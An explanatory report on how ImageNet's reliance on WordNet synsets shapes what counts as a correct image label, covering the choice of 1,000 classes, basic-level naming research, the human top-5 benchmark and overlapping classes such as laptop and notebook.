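# How ImageNet's WordNet categories shaped what counts as a correct image label

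## WordNet, ImageNet and the meaning of a label

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs that a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began to assemble in the late 2000s. Each photograph is filed under an entry from WordNet, a database of English words that is part dictionary and part thesaurus. Researchers use the photographs to train programs to recognise objects and to measure how well the programs do it. A program names a class for each photograph, and its answer counts as correct if it matches the photograph's WordNet entry.

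A sensible answer can fail that test. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph for which "missile" seems a good name, but its ImageNet label is "projectile". The paper includes three similar examples: a "stage" labeled "acoustic guitar", a "monastery" labeled "church", and a "Staffordshire bull terrier" labeled "American Staffordshire terrier". The guitar example is a different problem, since a photograph can show both a stage and a guitar. In the class list on the *Dataset Card for ImageNet* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, class 657 is "missile" and class 744 is "projectile, missile", so a person who answers "missile" for the first photograph is wrong even though the correct label includes that word.

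### What a WordNet entry holds

The psychologist George Miller started WordNet at Princeton University in the mid-1980s. *Introduction to WordNet*, by Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, traces WordNet's design to theories of how people store words in memory. WordNet was meant for use by programs that process text. Miller (1995) wrote in *WordNet* that ordinary dictionaries "evolved for the convenience of human readers, not for machines".

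Miller defined a word as a form (a string of letters) paired with a sense. Two words are synonyms if they share a sense. WordNet's basic unit, the synset, is the set of all forms that share one sense, so a synset can contain several forms and a form can belong to several synsets. In 1995 the database held more than 118,000 forms and 90,000 senses, which made more than 166,000 pairs. About 17% of the words had more than one sense, and about 40% had at least one synonym. The noun "leaf" belongs to three synsets. The synset for the plant organ also contains "leafage" and "foliage", the one for the sheet of paper also contains "folio", and the one for the hinged flap of a table contains only "leaf".

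Most synsets also carry a gloss, a short definition in ordinary English. Miller included glosses because WordNet has too few links between synsets to define words by those links alone. The links show that a sugar maple is a maple, for example, but not how it differs from other maples. The gloss is therefore often the only part of an entry that states how a synset differs from its close neighbours.

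Every synset also has an identifier made of a letter for the part of speech and a number. The identifier for "dog" is n02084071. Names alone are not enough to identify synsets because different synsets can share a name. ImageNet has one class for the crane that is a bird and another for the machine, which Hugging Face's list calls "crane_1" because the bird already has the name "crane".

The links are of several kinds, and two of them matter for nouns in pictures. The "is a kind of" link runs from a sugar maple to a maple, from a maple to a tree and from a tree to a plant. The "is a part of" link covers the brim of a hat, the gin in a martini and a ship in a fleet. Kind-of links chain together. Deng, Dong and colleagues, in *ImageNet*, the 2009 paper that announced the collection, illustrated one such chain with photographs at every step:

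husky → working dog → dog → canine → carnivore → placental → mammal

Each synset to the right of "husky" is one of its ancestors, and whatever is true of a mammal or a dog should be true of a husky. Deng and colleagues called this kind-of relation the most comprehensive and useful in WordNet, and it gives ImageNet its structure. ImageNet relies much less on part-of links, which is a drawback. "Convertible" and "car wheel" are both ImageNet classes and often appear together in photographs, but they look unrelated on the kind-of tree because neither is a kind of the other.

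The chain also depends on the kind of husky. ImageNet has separate classes for "Eskimo dog, husky" and "Siberian husky", so labeling a photograph of a Siberian husky "Eskimo dog, husky" would count as a mistake.

The table sets the *WordNet* entry for "missile" beside the *WordNet* entry for "projectile, missile".

| | missile | projectile, missile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | n03773504 | n04008634 |
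| Gloss (shortened) | "a rocket carrying a warhead of conventional or nuclear explosives" | a weapon "forcibly thrown or projected" at a target, but "not self-propelled" |
| Is a kind of | rocket; weapon | weapon |
| Some kinds of it | ballistic missile, guided missile, heat-seeking missile | arrow, bullet, dart, spitball |
| Class number in ImageNet | 657 | 744 |

HyperDic's *missile* page, a web version of the same data, adds part-of links from the rocket to a nose and a vane.

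The glosses distinguish the two classes only by whether the object propels itself. That is reasonable for a dictionary, but a still photograph often doesn't show it, though most people could tell a guided missile from a dart. The word "projectile" is also ambiguous. Open English Wordnet, a community-run continuation of the database, lists two noun senses: the thrown weapon, and a synset "rocket, projectile", which covers any vehicle with a rocket engine and is an ancestor of "missile". A rocket with a warhead is therefore a projectile in one sense of the word, but not in the sense ImageNet uses for class 744.

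Princeton no longer develops WordNet. *English WordNet 2019* (McCrae, Rademaker and colleagues, 2019) introduced an open-source successor that corrects many errors in earlier versions. These corrections do not automatically carry over to ImageNet, because its classes still point to synsets in the old Princeton edition.

### Why the ImageNet team chose WordNet

Li began working on the idea for ImageNet in 2006, when most researchers were trying to improve algorithms rather than data. In 2007 Li met Christiane Fellbaum, one of WordNet's creators, and the project then took its categories from WordNet.

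Two well-known collections took the obvious alternative and let people type whatever names they liked. In LabelMe, volunteers outlined objects and named them. The ESP game showed one picture to two players who could not confer and rewarded them for typing the same word against the clock. It produced labels for millions of images, but Deng and colleagues saw two faults in them. Players under time pressure converge on moderately general words, typing "bird" more often than "sparrow" or "vertebrate". A typed word also does not record its sense, so if both players type "bank", nobody can tell whether they meant a river bank or a financial institution. Deng and colleagues wrote that ImageNet "does not have this problem by construction".

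The argument works well for tags. If the label is a synset, its sense is fixed before any photographs are collected. Synonyms such as "laptop" and "laptop computer" belong to the same entry, so their photographs are grouped together. WordNet also came with a tree of kinds, far denser than any the vision field had built. The 2009 version of ImageNet had photographs for 147 categories of dog, which Deng and colleagues believed no other image collection could match.

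But WordNet could not supply the right pictures. TinyImages, an earlier collection that also took its categories from WordNet, was built by sending all of WordNet's words to image search engines and keeping the results. Deng and colleagues estimated that 10 to 25% of the images in an average TinyImages synset were clean. For ImageNet, they also paid people to check each photograph.

They planned on a very large scale. WordNet had about 80,000 noun synsets, and the 2009 paper set out to fill most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each, for a total of around 50 million within two years. A poster by the ImageNet team from the same period was bolder still and pictured more than 100 million images. What existed in 2009 was 3.2 million photographs under 5,247 synsets, in twelve branches such as mammals, vehicles, furniture and fruit. A version with 9 million followed in 2010, according to Luccioni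 and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*. By August 2014, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, reported, the count stood at 14,197,122 photographs under 21,841 synsets, or about 650 apiece. That is a little over a quarter of the synsets and of the photographs in the 2009 plan, and it was still much larger than other collections of its type. (In 2021 the team cut the full collection to about 13 million photographs, mainly by removing categories of people.)

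When people say "ImageNet", they usually mean ImageNet-1k, a much smaller subset of the full dataset. It comes from a yearly contest that the team started in 2010, for which it selected 1,000 synsets, none of them an ancestor of another. The list has not changed since 2012. ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for a final test whose labels the organisers keep secret. Because the validation labels are public, accuracy figures in published work normally refer to those 50,000 photographs, 50 for each class.

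### The assumption about word meaning

Looking back on the contest, Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that they had started from ImageNet's categories because ImageNet is built on WordNet and so "already takes care of disambiguating word meanings" and of merging synonyms into one category. The rest of this report tests that assumption.

Part of it is true. A synset has one sense, and no one who reads the entry n03773504 will take it for a dart. But Miller had claimed less for WordNet. He wrote that it "lists the alternatives from which choices must be made", and he considered a way of making those choices an unmet need. His examples came from sentences. "Flight" has eight senses in WordNet, but only one is likely to occur in a text about air travel. People who hear that someone nailed a board across a window do not notice that "board" has other meanings. They pick the sense from the neighbouring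 words, and Miller cited experiments in which the general topic of a text identified the right sense only about 80% of the time.

A photograph has no neighbouring words to indicate which WordNet sense applies, and the list of senses doesn't help a person or program choose one. Two glosses can differ even when a camera can't record the difference or an ordinary viewer wouldn't think to draw it. WordNet's editors separated senses because English speakers use the words differently in text. It's an open question how often those distinctions can also be made in pictures, and the answer may well vary from "zebra" to "projectile".

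The ImageNet team chose which synsets to illustrate, then searched the web for the words in each one. The synset used for a search became the proposed label for the photographs that search returned. Paid workers confirmed or rejected that one label for each photograph, without choosing among alternatives. Anyone could then score a model by comparing its predictions with the labels.

### How a guess becomes a score

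A model for ImageNet-1k ranks the 1,000 classes from most to least likely for each photograph. In the contest, each team submitted a text file in which each line listed five class numbers for one test photograph, in order of preference. Each photograph has one original label, and the usual measures compare the ranking with that label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs whose original label is the model's first guess, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose original label is among its first five.

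Suppose a model's first guesses for the four photographs printed by Tsipras and colleagues are "missile", "stage", "monastery" and "Staffordshire bull terrier". Each guess fits its photograph, but the model's top-1 accuracy is zero because the labels are "projectile", "acoustic guitar", "church" and "American Staffordshire terrier". If the model ranks "acoustic guitar" seventh and the other three labels second, its top-5 accuracy is 75%. The contest's organisers allowed five guesses mainly because many photographs contain several objects. With five guesses, a model also often gets credit when it has only confused similar names, but it can get credit after a real mistake too. For example, a model that ranks "airship" first and "missile" third for a photograph labelled "missile" gets full credit.

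These scores were influential in the 2010s. The best programs of 2011 had a top-5 error of about 25%. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet reduced that to about 16%, which led much of the field to adopt neural networks. The contest ended in 2017, when the winning entry's top-5 error was under 2.3%.

People still use the data heavily. Hugging Face counted 142,413 downloads of ImageNet-1k in a single month in the summer of 2026. That count includes repeat downloads by automated jobs, but it excludes copies held elsewhere. Models trained on some version of the full ImageNet also remain available. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 of them in a popular library of ready-made vision models. Only one was trained on the 2021 revision. Another 24 were trained on the 2011 release, which the ImageNet website no longer offers, and most of the rest on private variants made at Google or Microsoft.

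The meaning of a label matters more now that classifiers make fewer errors. By 2023 the best top-1 error on ImageNet-1k was below 9%, or fewer than 4,500 of the 50,000 validation photographs. In a sample of 10,000 of these, Tsipras and colleagues found that for nearly 40%, workers accepted some other class at least as often as the original label. The original labels may still be correct in these cases, because workers judged each name separately, and someone who cannot tell two terrier breeds apart will accept both names.

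## What people call the thing in a photograph

Labeling a photograph involves choosing how general a word to use. A picture of a whippet is also a picture of a dog, a mammal and an animal. WordNet has a synset for each of these and doesn't mark any of them as the preferred name. Psychologists had documented long before ImageNet that people prefer some levels of generality to others when they name things.

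### The usual name

*How Shall a Thing Be Called?* (Brown, 1958) examines how adults choose names for things when they talk to small children. A dime can also be called money, a metal object or a 1952 dime, and the dog on the lawn can also be called a boxer, a quadruped or Prince. Adults mostly agree on which name to use. A preference for the shortest and most common word would explain why they say "dog" rather than "quadruped", but not why they say "pineapple" rather than "fruit", which is shorter and more common.

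Brown concluded that the usual name for a thing sits at the "level of usual utility", which groups together things people treat alike. One dime buys as much as another, so shoppers don't need the name "1952 dime". The level can differ between speakers, since a dog's family calls it "Prince" but most other people call it "dog". Brown also thought that people see the usual name as what a thing "really" is and its other names as acts of imagination.

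Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, called this middle level the basic level. They defined it without relying on names, as the most general level at which members of a category share many features, have similar shapes and call for similar movements when people use them. In one experiment, students listed features for words at three levels. Only three features came up repeatedly for "furniture", compared with an average of nine for "chair", "table" and "lamp", and about ten for narrower terms such as "kitchen chair". Going from "furniture" to "chair" therefore adds much more information than going from "chair" to "kitchen chair".

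A later experiment in the same paper tested which names people use for pictures. The stimuli were 54 colour pictures, two for each of 27 things such as guitars, hammers and chairs. Ninety students each leafed through a packet of pictures and then wrote a name under each one. Some packets held nine pictures from nine different groups, so "furniture" was enough to identify the chair. Others held all 54, so only a name like "kitchen chair" could distinguish the two chairs. The choice of packet made almost no difference to the names students wrote. Of 1,618 names, 1,595 were at the basic level, 14 were more specific and one was more general.

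The students knew other words they could have used. A separate group made no mistakes with the general names and few with the specific names of man-made things, though they did badly on fish and mixed up oaks and maples. Word frequency doesn't explain the students' choices, because the more general word was the more common one in English in nine of 15 comparisons. The students probably agreed more than they would have on everyday photographs, since Rosch and colleagues had picked objects whose place in the hierarchy five judges agreed on.

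Rosch and colleagues had expected "maple", "trout" and "sparrow" to be basic-level names, because anthropologists had found that people who live close to plants and animals name them at about that level. But for the students in their study, the basic level was "tree", "fish" and "bird". The researchers attributed this to city life. One participant, a former airplane mechanic, could list far more features of airplanes than the others, with separate sets of movements for different engines. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later confirmed the effect of expertise, finding that experts used specific names as often as basic-level ones in their own field.

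Unusual members of a category are an exception to basic-level naming. Rosch and colleagues predicted that people would recognise a penguin or a bean bag chair as such before they thought of "bird" or "chair". In 1984, the psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur and colleagues developed this idea and called the name people reach first the "entry level". Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda explain in *Object Naming in Language and Vision* (2020) that the entry level for a sparrow is "bird", the basic-level name, but for a penguin it is "penguin". This makes everyday names hard to generate from WordNet, because no fixed number of steps up the tree leads to all of them.

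### Why ImageNet went below the usual name

Deng and colleagues on the ImageNet team cited Rosch's work to explain why players of the ESP game so often typed "bird". They then counted the mammal labels from the game and from ImageNet at each depth of the WordNet tree. The game's labels were concentrated around the basic level, while ImageNet's were spread more evenly and reached much further down. The ImageNet level with the most mammal photographs held 197,850 of about 862,000, or less than a quarter.

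Deng and colleagues counted ImageNet's more specific labels as a strength, and for training data they have a good argument. WordNet records that a sparrow is a kind of bird, so a photograph labeled "sparrow" can also serve as an example of a bird. If the label is only "bird", someone has to look at the photograph again before it can serve as an example of a sparrow. Tags from a word-matching game are therefore close to useless for training a program to tell sparrows from finches.

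Specific labels are harder for people to check. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that categories get harder to tell apart further down the tree and gave Siamese and Burmese cats as an example. The argument for specific labels also depends on users being able to move up the tree to a more general label. ImageNet-1k scoring doesn't allow that, because "dog" is not one of the classes, and it treats "whippet" and "teapot" as equally wrong guesses for an Italian greyhound.

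The 1,000 classes also vary in how specific they are. Early entries in the alphabetical list include "abacus", "accordion" and "ambulance", which most people would say unprompted. They also include "affenpinscher", "agama" and "American coot", for which most people would say "dog", "lizard" and "bird". The contest's organisers later added more dog breeds, which made the list more specific. A single accuracy figure therefore averages over classes most people can name and classes they would need a field guide to identify.

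### How far WordNet is from everyday names

In *From Large Scale Image Categorization to Entry-Level Categories*, Ordonez, Deng and colleagues (2013) compared ImageNet's categories with the names people use. They took 500 ImageNet synsets from the bottom of the tree, showed online workers ten photographs from each and asked what the thing was. Eight workers named each synset. For 447 of the 500, at least three of the eight gave the same name, which is a low threshold for agreement. Some of the names were broader than ImageNet's categories. Workers called *Grampus griseus* a dolphin, a Weimaraner a dog, a whinchat a bird and a yellow-bellied marmot a squirrel.

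Ordonez and colleagues then tried to predict these names automatically. For a synset *v*, their simplest method considers *v* and all its ancestors and picks the candidate *w* with the highest value of

φ(*w*) − λψ(*w*, *v*)

Here φ(*w*) is the logarithm of how often the synset's most common word appears on the web, ψ(*w*, *v*) is the distance between the two synsets in the tree, and λ is the weight given to distance. The method tends to choose very general words when λ is near zero, keeps *Grampus griseus* when λ is large, and gives "dolphin" for a value in between.

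The method can only move up WordNet's hierarchy, though, and the everyday name isn't always above the synset. Workers called the rhea, a large South American bird, an ostrich. A rhea is not a kind of ostrich, so the formula gave "bird". Ordonez and colleagues also found that WordNet did not list "kitten" as a kind of cat or "tulip" as a kind of flower. So for some classes, a score that accepted any ancestor of the label would still reject what most people say.

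Those workers saw ten photographs at a time and were naming a category. For single photographs the best evidence is ManyNames, a dataset that Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda built from about 25,000 pictures of ordinary scenes. A red box marked one object in each picture, and about 36 people typed the first name that came to mind. Some of them named the wrong object, such as the food on a table instead of the table. Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming*, had three more people check each name that at least two people had given, and removed the mistakes. In the cleaned data, the most common name for an object accounted for 80% of the answers on average, and an object had 2.2 names. Agreement varied a good deal with the subject:

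| Kind of object | Names per object | Share of answers giving the most common name |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and plants | 1.3 | 95% |
| Buildings | 2.1 | 83% |
| Home | 2.1 | 81% |
| Food | 2.4 | 80% |
| Vehicles | 2.1 | 79% |
| Clothing | 2.4 | 77% |
| People | 3.3 | 65% |

The figure for animals is high largely because people name them at the basic level, so high agreement doesn't mean that their names match ImageNet's many animal classes. For one photograph, 24 people typed "dog" and two typed "dalmatian". For another, 16 typed "bear", six "polar bear" and three "animal". ImageNet-1k has separate classes for dalmatians and polar bears, so in both cases fewer people typed the matching name than the basic-level one.

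The preferred name can also change between two photographs of the same kind of thing. In one photograph, 27 people called the duck "bird" and eight called it "duck". In another, 33 people said "duck" and three said "bird". A table that gives each synset one everyday name would get one of these pictures wrong.

Generality explains only part of the variation. In the original ManyNames data, Silberer and colleagues checked how people's alternative names for each object related to the WordNet synset already attached to it. About 28% of these names were ancestors of the synset, such as "clothing" for a jacket. For 58%, they found no relation in WordNet, as with "sweatshirt" for a jacket. The 58% is too high, because the data still contained names for the wrong object and a program had assumed the first WordNet sense of every word. Still, some pairs of names plainly differ in something other than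 generality. The same plate of food can be called "toast" or "dessert", depending on whether the speaker is thinking of what it is made of or when people eat it.

Silberer and colleagues measured how much a model's score drops when only one name counts as correct. They tested Bottom-Up, a widely used model that finds and names objects, on 1,145 photographs. It gave the name people used most often 73% of the time and an acceptable name 88% of the time. People's own answers, scored in the same way, reached 76% and 91%. The model was close to human level on both measures, but the 73% alone would have made it look much worse than it was.

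Most of this evidence comes from speakers of English. Kučerová and List (2025), in *Everybody Likes to Sleep*, note that most researchers who study object naming work within a single language, and they compare naming data from 30 languages. *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023) asked Mandarin speakers to name a sample of the ManyNames pictures. For one picture where some English speakers had typed "ball", the Mandarin speakers typed "acrobatics".

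Models that learn from human text seem to pick up the human habit of using basic-level names. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, asked two small vision-language models to describe the main subject of 28,250 pictures in as few words as possible. Llama 3.2 Vision used the picture's basic-level name in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%. When the prompt told the models to answer as an expert on the subject, the shares fell to 54% and 49%. Human experts also use basic-level names less often in their own subject. The evidence is fairly weak, because the drop under the expert prompt is small and the method looked for one particular word, so a synonym or a plain mistake counted as a name at some other level. Still, it suggests that a model answering freely will often say "dog" where the ImageNet-1k label is a breed.

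### Testing people on the 1,000 classes

By 2014 the contest's organisers wanted to compare the models' scores on ImageNet-1k with a person's. Letting people name objects freely would not have worked, since "dog" matches none of the classes. Russakovsky and colleagues instead built a web page that showed one photograph next to the full list of 1,000 classes, each with its title and 13 example photographs from the training set. The list followed the order of the WordNet tree, so related classes, such as motor vehicles, appeared together. The annotator could scroll through the list or search it by text, and chose five classes, as in the contest.

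Untrained people found it extremely difficult to pick the right class from ImageNet's list. Their most common mistake was to overlook the right class because they did not know it was on the list, which Russakovsky and colleagues called "class unawareness". So the published figures come from two annotators described as "expert" because they had practised with the list, not because they knew about birds or dogs.

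Annotator A1 practiced on 500 photographs, then labeled 1,500 test photographs with a top-5 error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the model that won the 2014 contest, had an error of 6.8% on the same photographs. Annotator A2 practiced on only 100, then labeled 258 with an error of 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8%. Labeling took about a minute per photograph on average. Many photographs took only a moment, but identifying a breed of dog or a species of monkey could take several minutes.

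Russakovsky and colleagues went through the mistakes on A1's 1,500 photographs by hand. Their approximate counts of the main causes show that the person and the model failed in different ways:

| Cause of the error | A1 (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Closely similar kinds, such as dog breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Class unawareness | 18 | – |
| Several objects in the photograph | 12 | 24 |
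| Too few examples to show how a class varies | 4 | – |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter | 0 | 13 |
| Abstract depiction, such as a sketch or plush toy | 0 | 6 |

(About five more photographs had wrong labels, which cost both sides roughly equally.)

Confusing similar kinds accounts for 37% of A1's errors, and not knowing that a class existed accounts for another 24%. In the second group, A1 could see the object, and it was usually clear that the label applied once somebody pointed out the class. A1 made a few other errors because the 13 example images showed too little variety. If every Kelpie in the row had a black coat, a brown dog did not look like a Kelpie. None of A1's errors came from failing to make out a small object, which was one of GoogLeNet's main weaknesses. A1 could infer a mostly hidden quill from a few feathers near a person's hand.

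A2's results show how much depends on practice with the list. Failure to spot or consider the right class caused 48.8% of A2's errors, or about 15 of 31. Without those errors, A2's error rate would have been about 6%, almost the same as GoogLeNet's on the same photographs. A1's would have fallen from 5.1% to 3.9%. This calculation is generous, because an annotator who thinks of the right class may still not choose it, but it roughly estimates how much "human error" has little to do with seeing.

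A model cannot make this mistake, because it ranks the whole list every time. It has also trained on more than a million labeled photographs, while a person who had never heard of a Kelpie had 13 to learn from. The comparison is a fair test of how people and models perform on ImageNet-1k, but a poor measure of human eyesight. It also doesn't test naming, because the annotators couldn't use the names they would normally use.

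Two annotators are also a very small sample. A1 and A2 both labeled 204 of the photographs. Both were right on 174, only A1 on 19, only A2 on six, and neither on five. Russakovsky and colleagues used this overlap to estimate an "optimistic" human error of 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet, by counting a photograph as correct if either annotator got it right. This isn't a fair comparison, because the two annotators together had up to ten guesses per photograph and the model had five.

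A1's 5.1% nevertheless became the field's "human level". In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a model with a top-5 error of 4.94% and described this as the first published result to surpass humans on the challenge. On 1,500 photographs, the difference between 5.1% and 4.94% is about two photographs, well within the sampling error of A1's score. The paper warned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Its examples of hard classes that the model got right were "coucal" (a bird), "komondor" (a dog) and "yellow lady's slipper" (an orchid), which many people could not name.

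Russakovsky and colleagues expected practice to reduce class unawareness and specialists to reduce confusion between similar kinds. Later human tests, which accept several labels for a photograph, ranked people and models in yet another order. The difficulty also affects people who judge labels. Tsipras and colleagues warned in 2020 that non-expert annotators may no longer be able to tell real progress from a model's adaptation to ImageNet's quirks.

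The annotators who relabeled images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia. They were not wildlife experts, and some classes were outside their cultural experience. They relied on online resources and a shared table of class definitions. The table kept their labels consistent, but a wrong definition would affect the labels of every photograph containing that class.

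## Choosing 1,000 classes from a dictionary

By 2010 ImageNet had photographs for thousands of synsets, of which the organisers of the first contest needed 1,000. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the organisers picked synsets at random, then removed by hand any that seemed too obscure. They can't have been very strict, since the final list still includes "coucal" and "agama".

The organisers then revised the list twice. In 2011 they added a task in which programs had to draw a box around the object as well as name it, and they replaced 321 synsets. They removed categories such as "New Zealand beach", because it is hard to draw a box around a beach, and added categories for which ImageNet already had boxes. In 2012 they replaced another 90 synsets with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120. PASCAL VOC, the older contest that served as a model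 for this one, had a single class for dogs among its 20 classes.

The list has stayed the same since then, and 639 synsets were on it in all five contests from 2010 to 2014. So 50 of the 90 synsets dropped in 2012 had been added only the year before.

The selection process was not designed to sample evenly from the things people see. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) notes that dog breeds make up more than a tenth of the classes, and asks whether the list reflects human experience or that of dog owners. It also asks whether "iPod" should have been its own class, when "music player" would have stayed relevant longer.

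### The rule against overlap

The organisers imposed one condition on the list as a whole, which was that no synset could be an ancestor of another. "Dog" is an ancestor of "whippet", for example, so they can't both be classes, because every photograph of a whippet would then have two right answers. Russakovsky and colleagues describe the resulting list as having no overlap between synsets.

A chosen synset can still have narrower synsets below it. The contest ignores those, so the list works like a copy of WordNet's tree with some branches cut short. (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* describes the classes as leaf nodes, meaning entries with nothing below them. But "missile" has "guided missile" and several other kinds below it.)

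The rule is about links in WordNet. For classes to be exclusive, something stronger has to hold, namely that no object in the world belongs to both. Here are two of the classes with the paths that lead up from them, leaving out some steps:

African elephant → elephant → … → mammal

tusker → … → mammal

Neither "African elephant" nor "tusker" is an ancestor of the other in WordNet, so the rule allows both classes. But an African elephant with tusks is also a tusker. The classes overlap because WordNet divides mammals in more than one way, with one branch sorting them by species and another grouping those with tusks.

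The rule also doesn't account for photographs that show more than one kind of object, because it only compares the kinds with each other. Better links in WordNet would not fix this. No sea anemone is an anemone fish, but both labels are right for a picture with one of each.

### Kinds of overlap

Kisel and colleagues sorted the troublesome classes by how they are related. In the simplest relationship, one class is a special case of another. In their scheme, the African and Indian elephants are kinds of "tusker", and "bathtub" is a kind of "tub, vat". Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed the remaining mistakes of two very accurate models and found more such overlaps. A coffee mug is a cup, a cassette player is a tape player, and Siberian huskies and malamutes are Eskimo dogs.

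If WordNet had recorded these as kind-of links, the rule would have kept one class of each pair off the list. Some of the missing links look like oversights, such as the one from "cassette player" to "tape player". The missing link from elephants to "tusker" is easier to defend, since most female Asian elephants have no visible tusks.

A loose definition can also make one class cover others. WordNet defines a weasel as a "small carnivorous mammal with short legs and elongated body and neck", which also fits the mink, the polecat and the black-footed ferret, all separate classes. It defines a tabby as "a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black" and a tiger cat as "a cat having a striped coat". In some dictionaries, mottling includes stripes, so a grey cat with black stripes could be either.

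Having classes for both objects and their parts causes a different problem. "Space bar" and "computer keyboard" are both classes, and so are "car wheel", "minivan", "sports car" and "convertible". The rule allows these pairs because it doesn't cover WordNet's part-of links. Kisel and colleagues point out that a car hardly ever exists without a wheel, though a wheel can exist without a car. Most pictures of whole cars therefore have at least two right labels, while a close-up of a wheel may have one.

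In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the validation set, and 40% of the photographs of convertibles received the label "car wheel". The true share is probably higher, because raters judged only labels that models had proposed and didn't see photographs on which all the models agreed with the original label.

Some classes overlap without either containing the other, so one object can belong to both. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* gives the example of a wool cardigan. "Cardigan" and "wool" are both ImageNet classes, but some cardigans are cotton, and other things contain wool. One validation photograph shows a woollen cucumber, which the annotators labeled both "cucumber" and "wool". "Wall clock" and "analog clock" overlap in the same way, since some wall clocks are digital and some analog clocks stand on a shelf. Separate entries for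 a material and a garment make sense in a dictionary, which doesn't need to note that a photograph will usually show the two together.

Finally, some separate objects tend to appear in the same pictures, such as a microphone and a stage, or a hammer and a nail. Kisel and colleagues found a photograph labeled "mouse, computer mouse" that shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a printer, a desk and an iPod.

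Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a model would match a photograph's original label if it picked at random from all the valid ones. On photographs labeled "desktop computer", 87% of which also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard, it would match only 29.9% of the time. But two of the strongest real models of 2020 matched the original label 71.1% of the time, and an older one, VGG16, matched it 60.0% of the time.

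The real models can't have done this by recognising objects better, because the imaginary model makes no mistakes. They must have learned which of several correct labels an image tends to have in ImageNet. Beyer and colleagues call this overfitting to biases in the labels. Some of these biases may reflect real differences between the photographs. A search for "desktop computer" perhaps returns pictures of the whole machine on its desk more often than a search for "monitor" does, and a person could learn that convention too. But a model that has learned this pattern in ImageNet's pictures is no better at recognising computers.

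### Laptop and notebook

The best-known overlap is between "laptop, laptop computer" and "notebook, notebook computer". WordNet defines the first as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and the second as "a small compact portable computer". It lists them separately, presumably because "notebook" once meant a slimmer, lighter and less powerful machine than "laptop". Most people now use the two words interchangeably.

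Kisel and colleagues take the glosses to mean that every laptop is a notebook. It is just as plausible that every notebook is a laptop, since a small compact computer will surely fit on a lap. Either way, a worker who reads either gloss next to a picture of a portable computer has no reason to say no.

To see how much the photographs differ, Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open-source model that classifies a photograph by comparing it with written class names, on the training photographs of both classes:

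| Original label | OpenCLIP chose "laptop" | OpenCLIP chose "notebook" | OpenCLIP chose another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| laptop | 35.8% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| notebook | 17.2% | 65.8% | 17.0% |

OpenCLIP classified more of the photographs labelled "laptop" as notebooks than as laptops. Among the photographs it placed in one of the two classes, its choice matched the label for 45% of the laptops and 79% of the notebooks, an average of 62%. Kisel and colleagues describe the result as not far from random guessing, which is about right, since guessing would average 50%. The two sets of pictures, or the ways people caption them online, may differ slightly, but not enough for a buyer to recognise two products.

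Tsipras and colleagues found several pairs like this, including "rifle" and "assault rifle", where workers regularly accepted both names for photographs from either class. On the worst pairs, even the best models scored below 40%, and no model did much better than chance at choosing between the two classes. Scores on these pairs had hardly changed while overall accuracy rose. The task's setup was partly to blame, because the Wikipedia links workers saw for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" overlapped.

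Tsipras and colleagues also found pairs of classes that models could separate but workers couldn't. The photographs of the two classes probably differed in ways the workers lacked the knowledge to see. Classes that people confuse therefore don't always overlap. For example, two terrier breeds are hard to tell apart but mutually exclusive, unlike laptops and notebooks, which are easy to recognise but overlap.

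### How many classes are affected

Kisel and colleagues counted 151 problem classes and arranged them in 48 groups of two to ten. They started from the classes on which EfficientNet-L2, a strong model, had high error rates, clustered them automatically, and then examined by hand how the classes in each cluster were related. OpenCLIP's accuracy on the validation photographs was 73.47% for the 151 classes and 86.59% for the other 849.

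The 151 classes contain about 15% of the validation photographs but account for about 26% of OpenCLIP's errors. If OpenCLIP had been as accurate on them as on the other classes, its overall accuracy would have been 86.59% instead of 84.61%. Leading models often differ by less than that.

Overlap can't explain the whole gap, though. The search began with classes on which another model did poorly, so the 151 were likely to score badly for other reasons too, including labeling mistakes. A fairer test would compare them with equally hard classes that don't overlap with any others.

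The count also depends on the criteria used. Beyer and colleagues counted 253 classes by including every class for which their imaginary model would match the original label less than 90% of the time. They left out closely similar animals because raters often get those wrong. Their figure includes more classes that merely appear together, such as "keyboard" and "desk".

### What a designer could do about it

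Researchers have usually kept laptop and notebook as separate classes but treated the two labels as interchangeable when scoring a model. Merging them is the obvious alternative, since it would create a single class with 2,600 training photographs and few people would miss the distinction. But every published score uses the 1,000-class list, so results on a list of 999 would be hard to compare with earlier ones.

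Merging works less well when one class includes the other. A bathtub is a tub, but a wooden vat for treading grapes is a tub and not a bathtub, and a merged class would hide the mistake of labeling it "bathtub". For such pairs, Vasudevan and colleagues therefore merged in one direction only, accepting "tub" for a photograph of a bathtub but not "bathtub" for every photograph of a tub. "Laptop" and "notebook", by contrast, are interchangeable.

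They were less careful with the weasel family, and treated weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets as one class. Merging them may be sensible given how muddled the glosses and photographs are, but the black-footed ferret is endangered, and anyone counting ferrets would want to know that a model could tell one from a mink.

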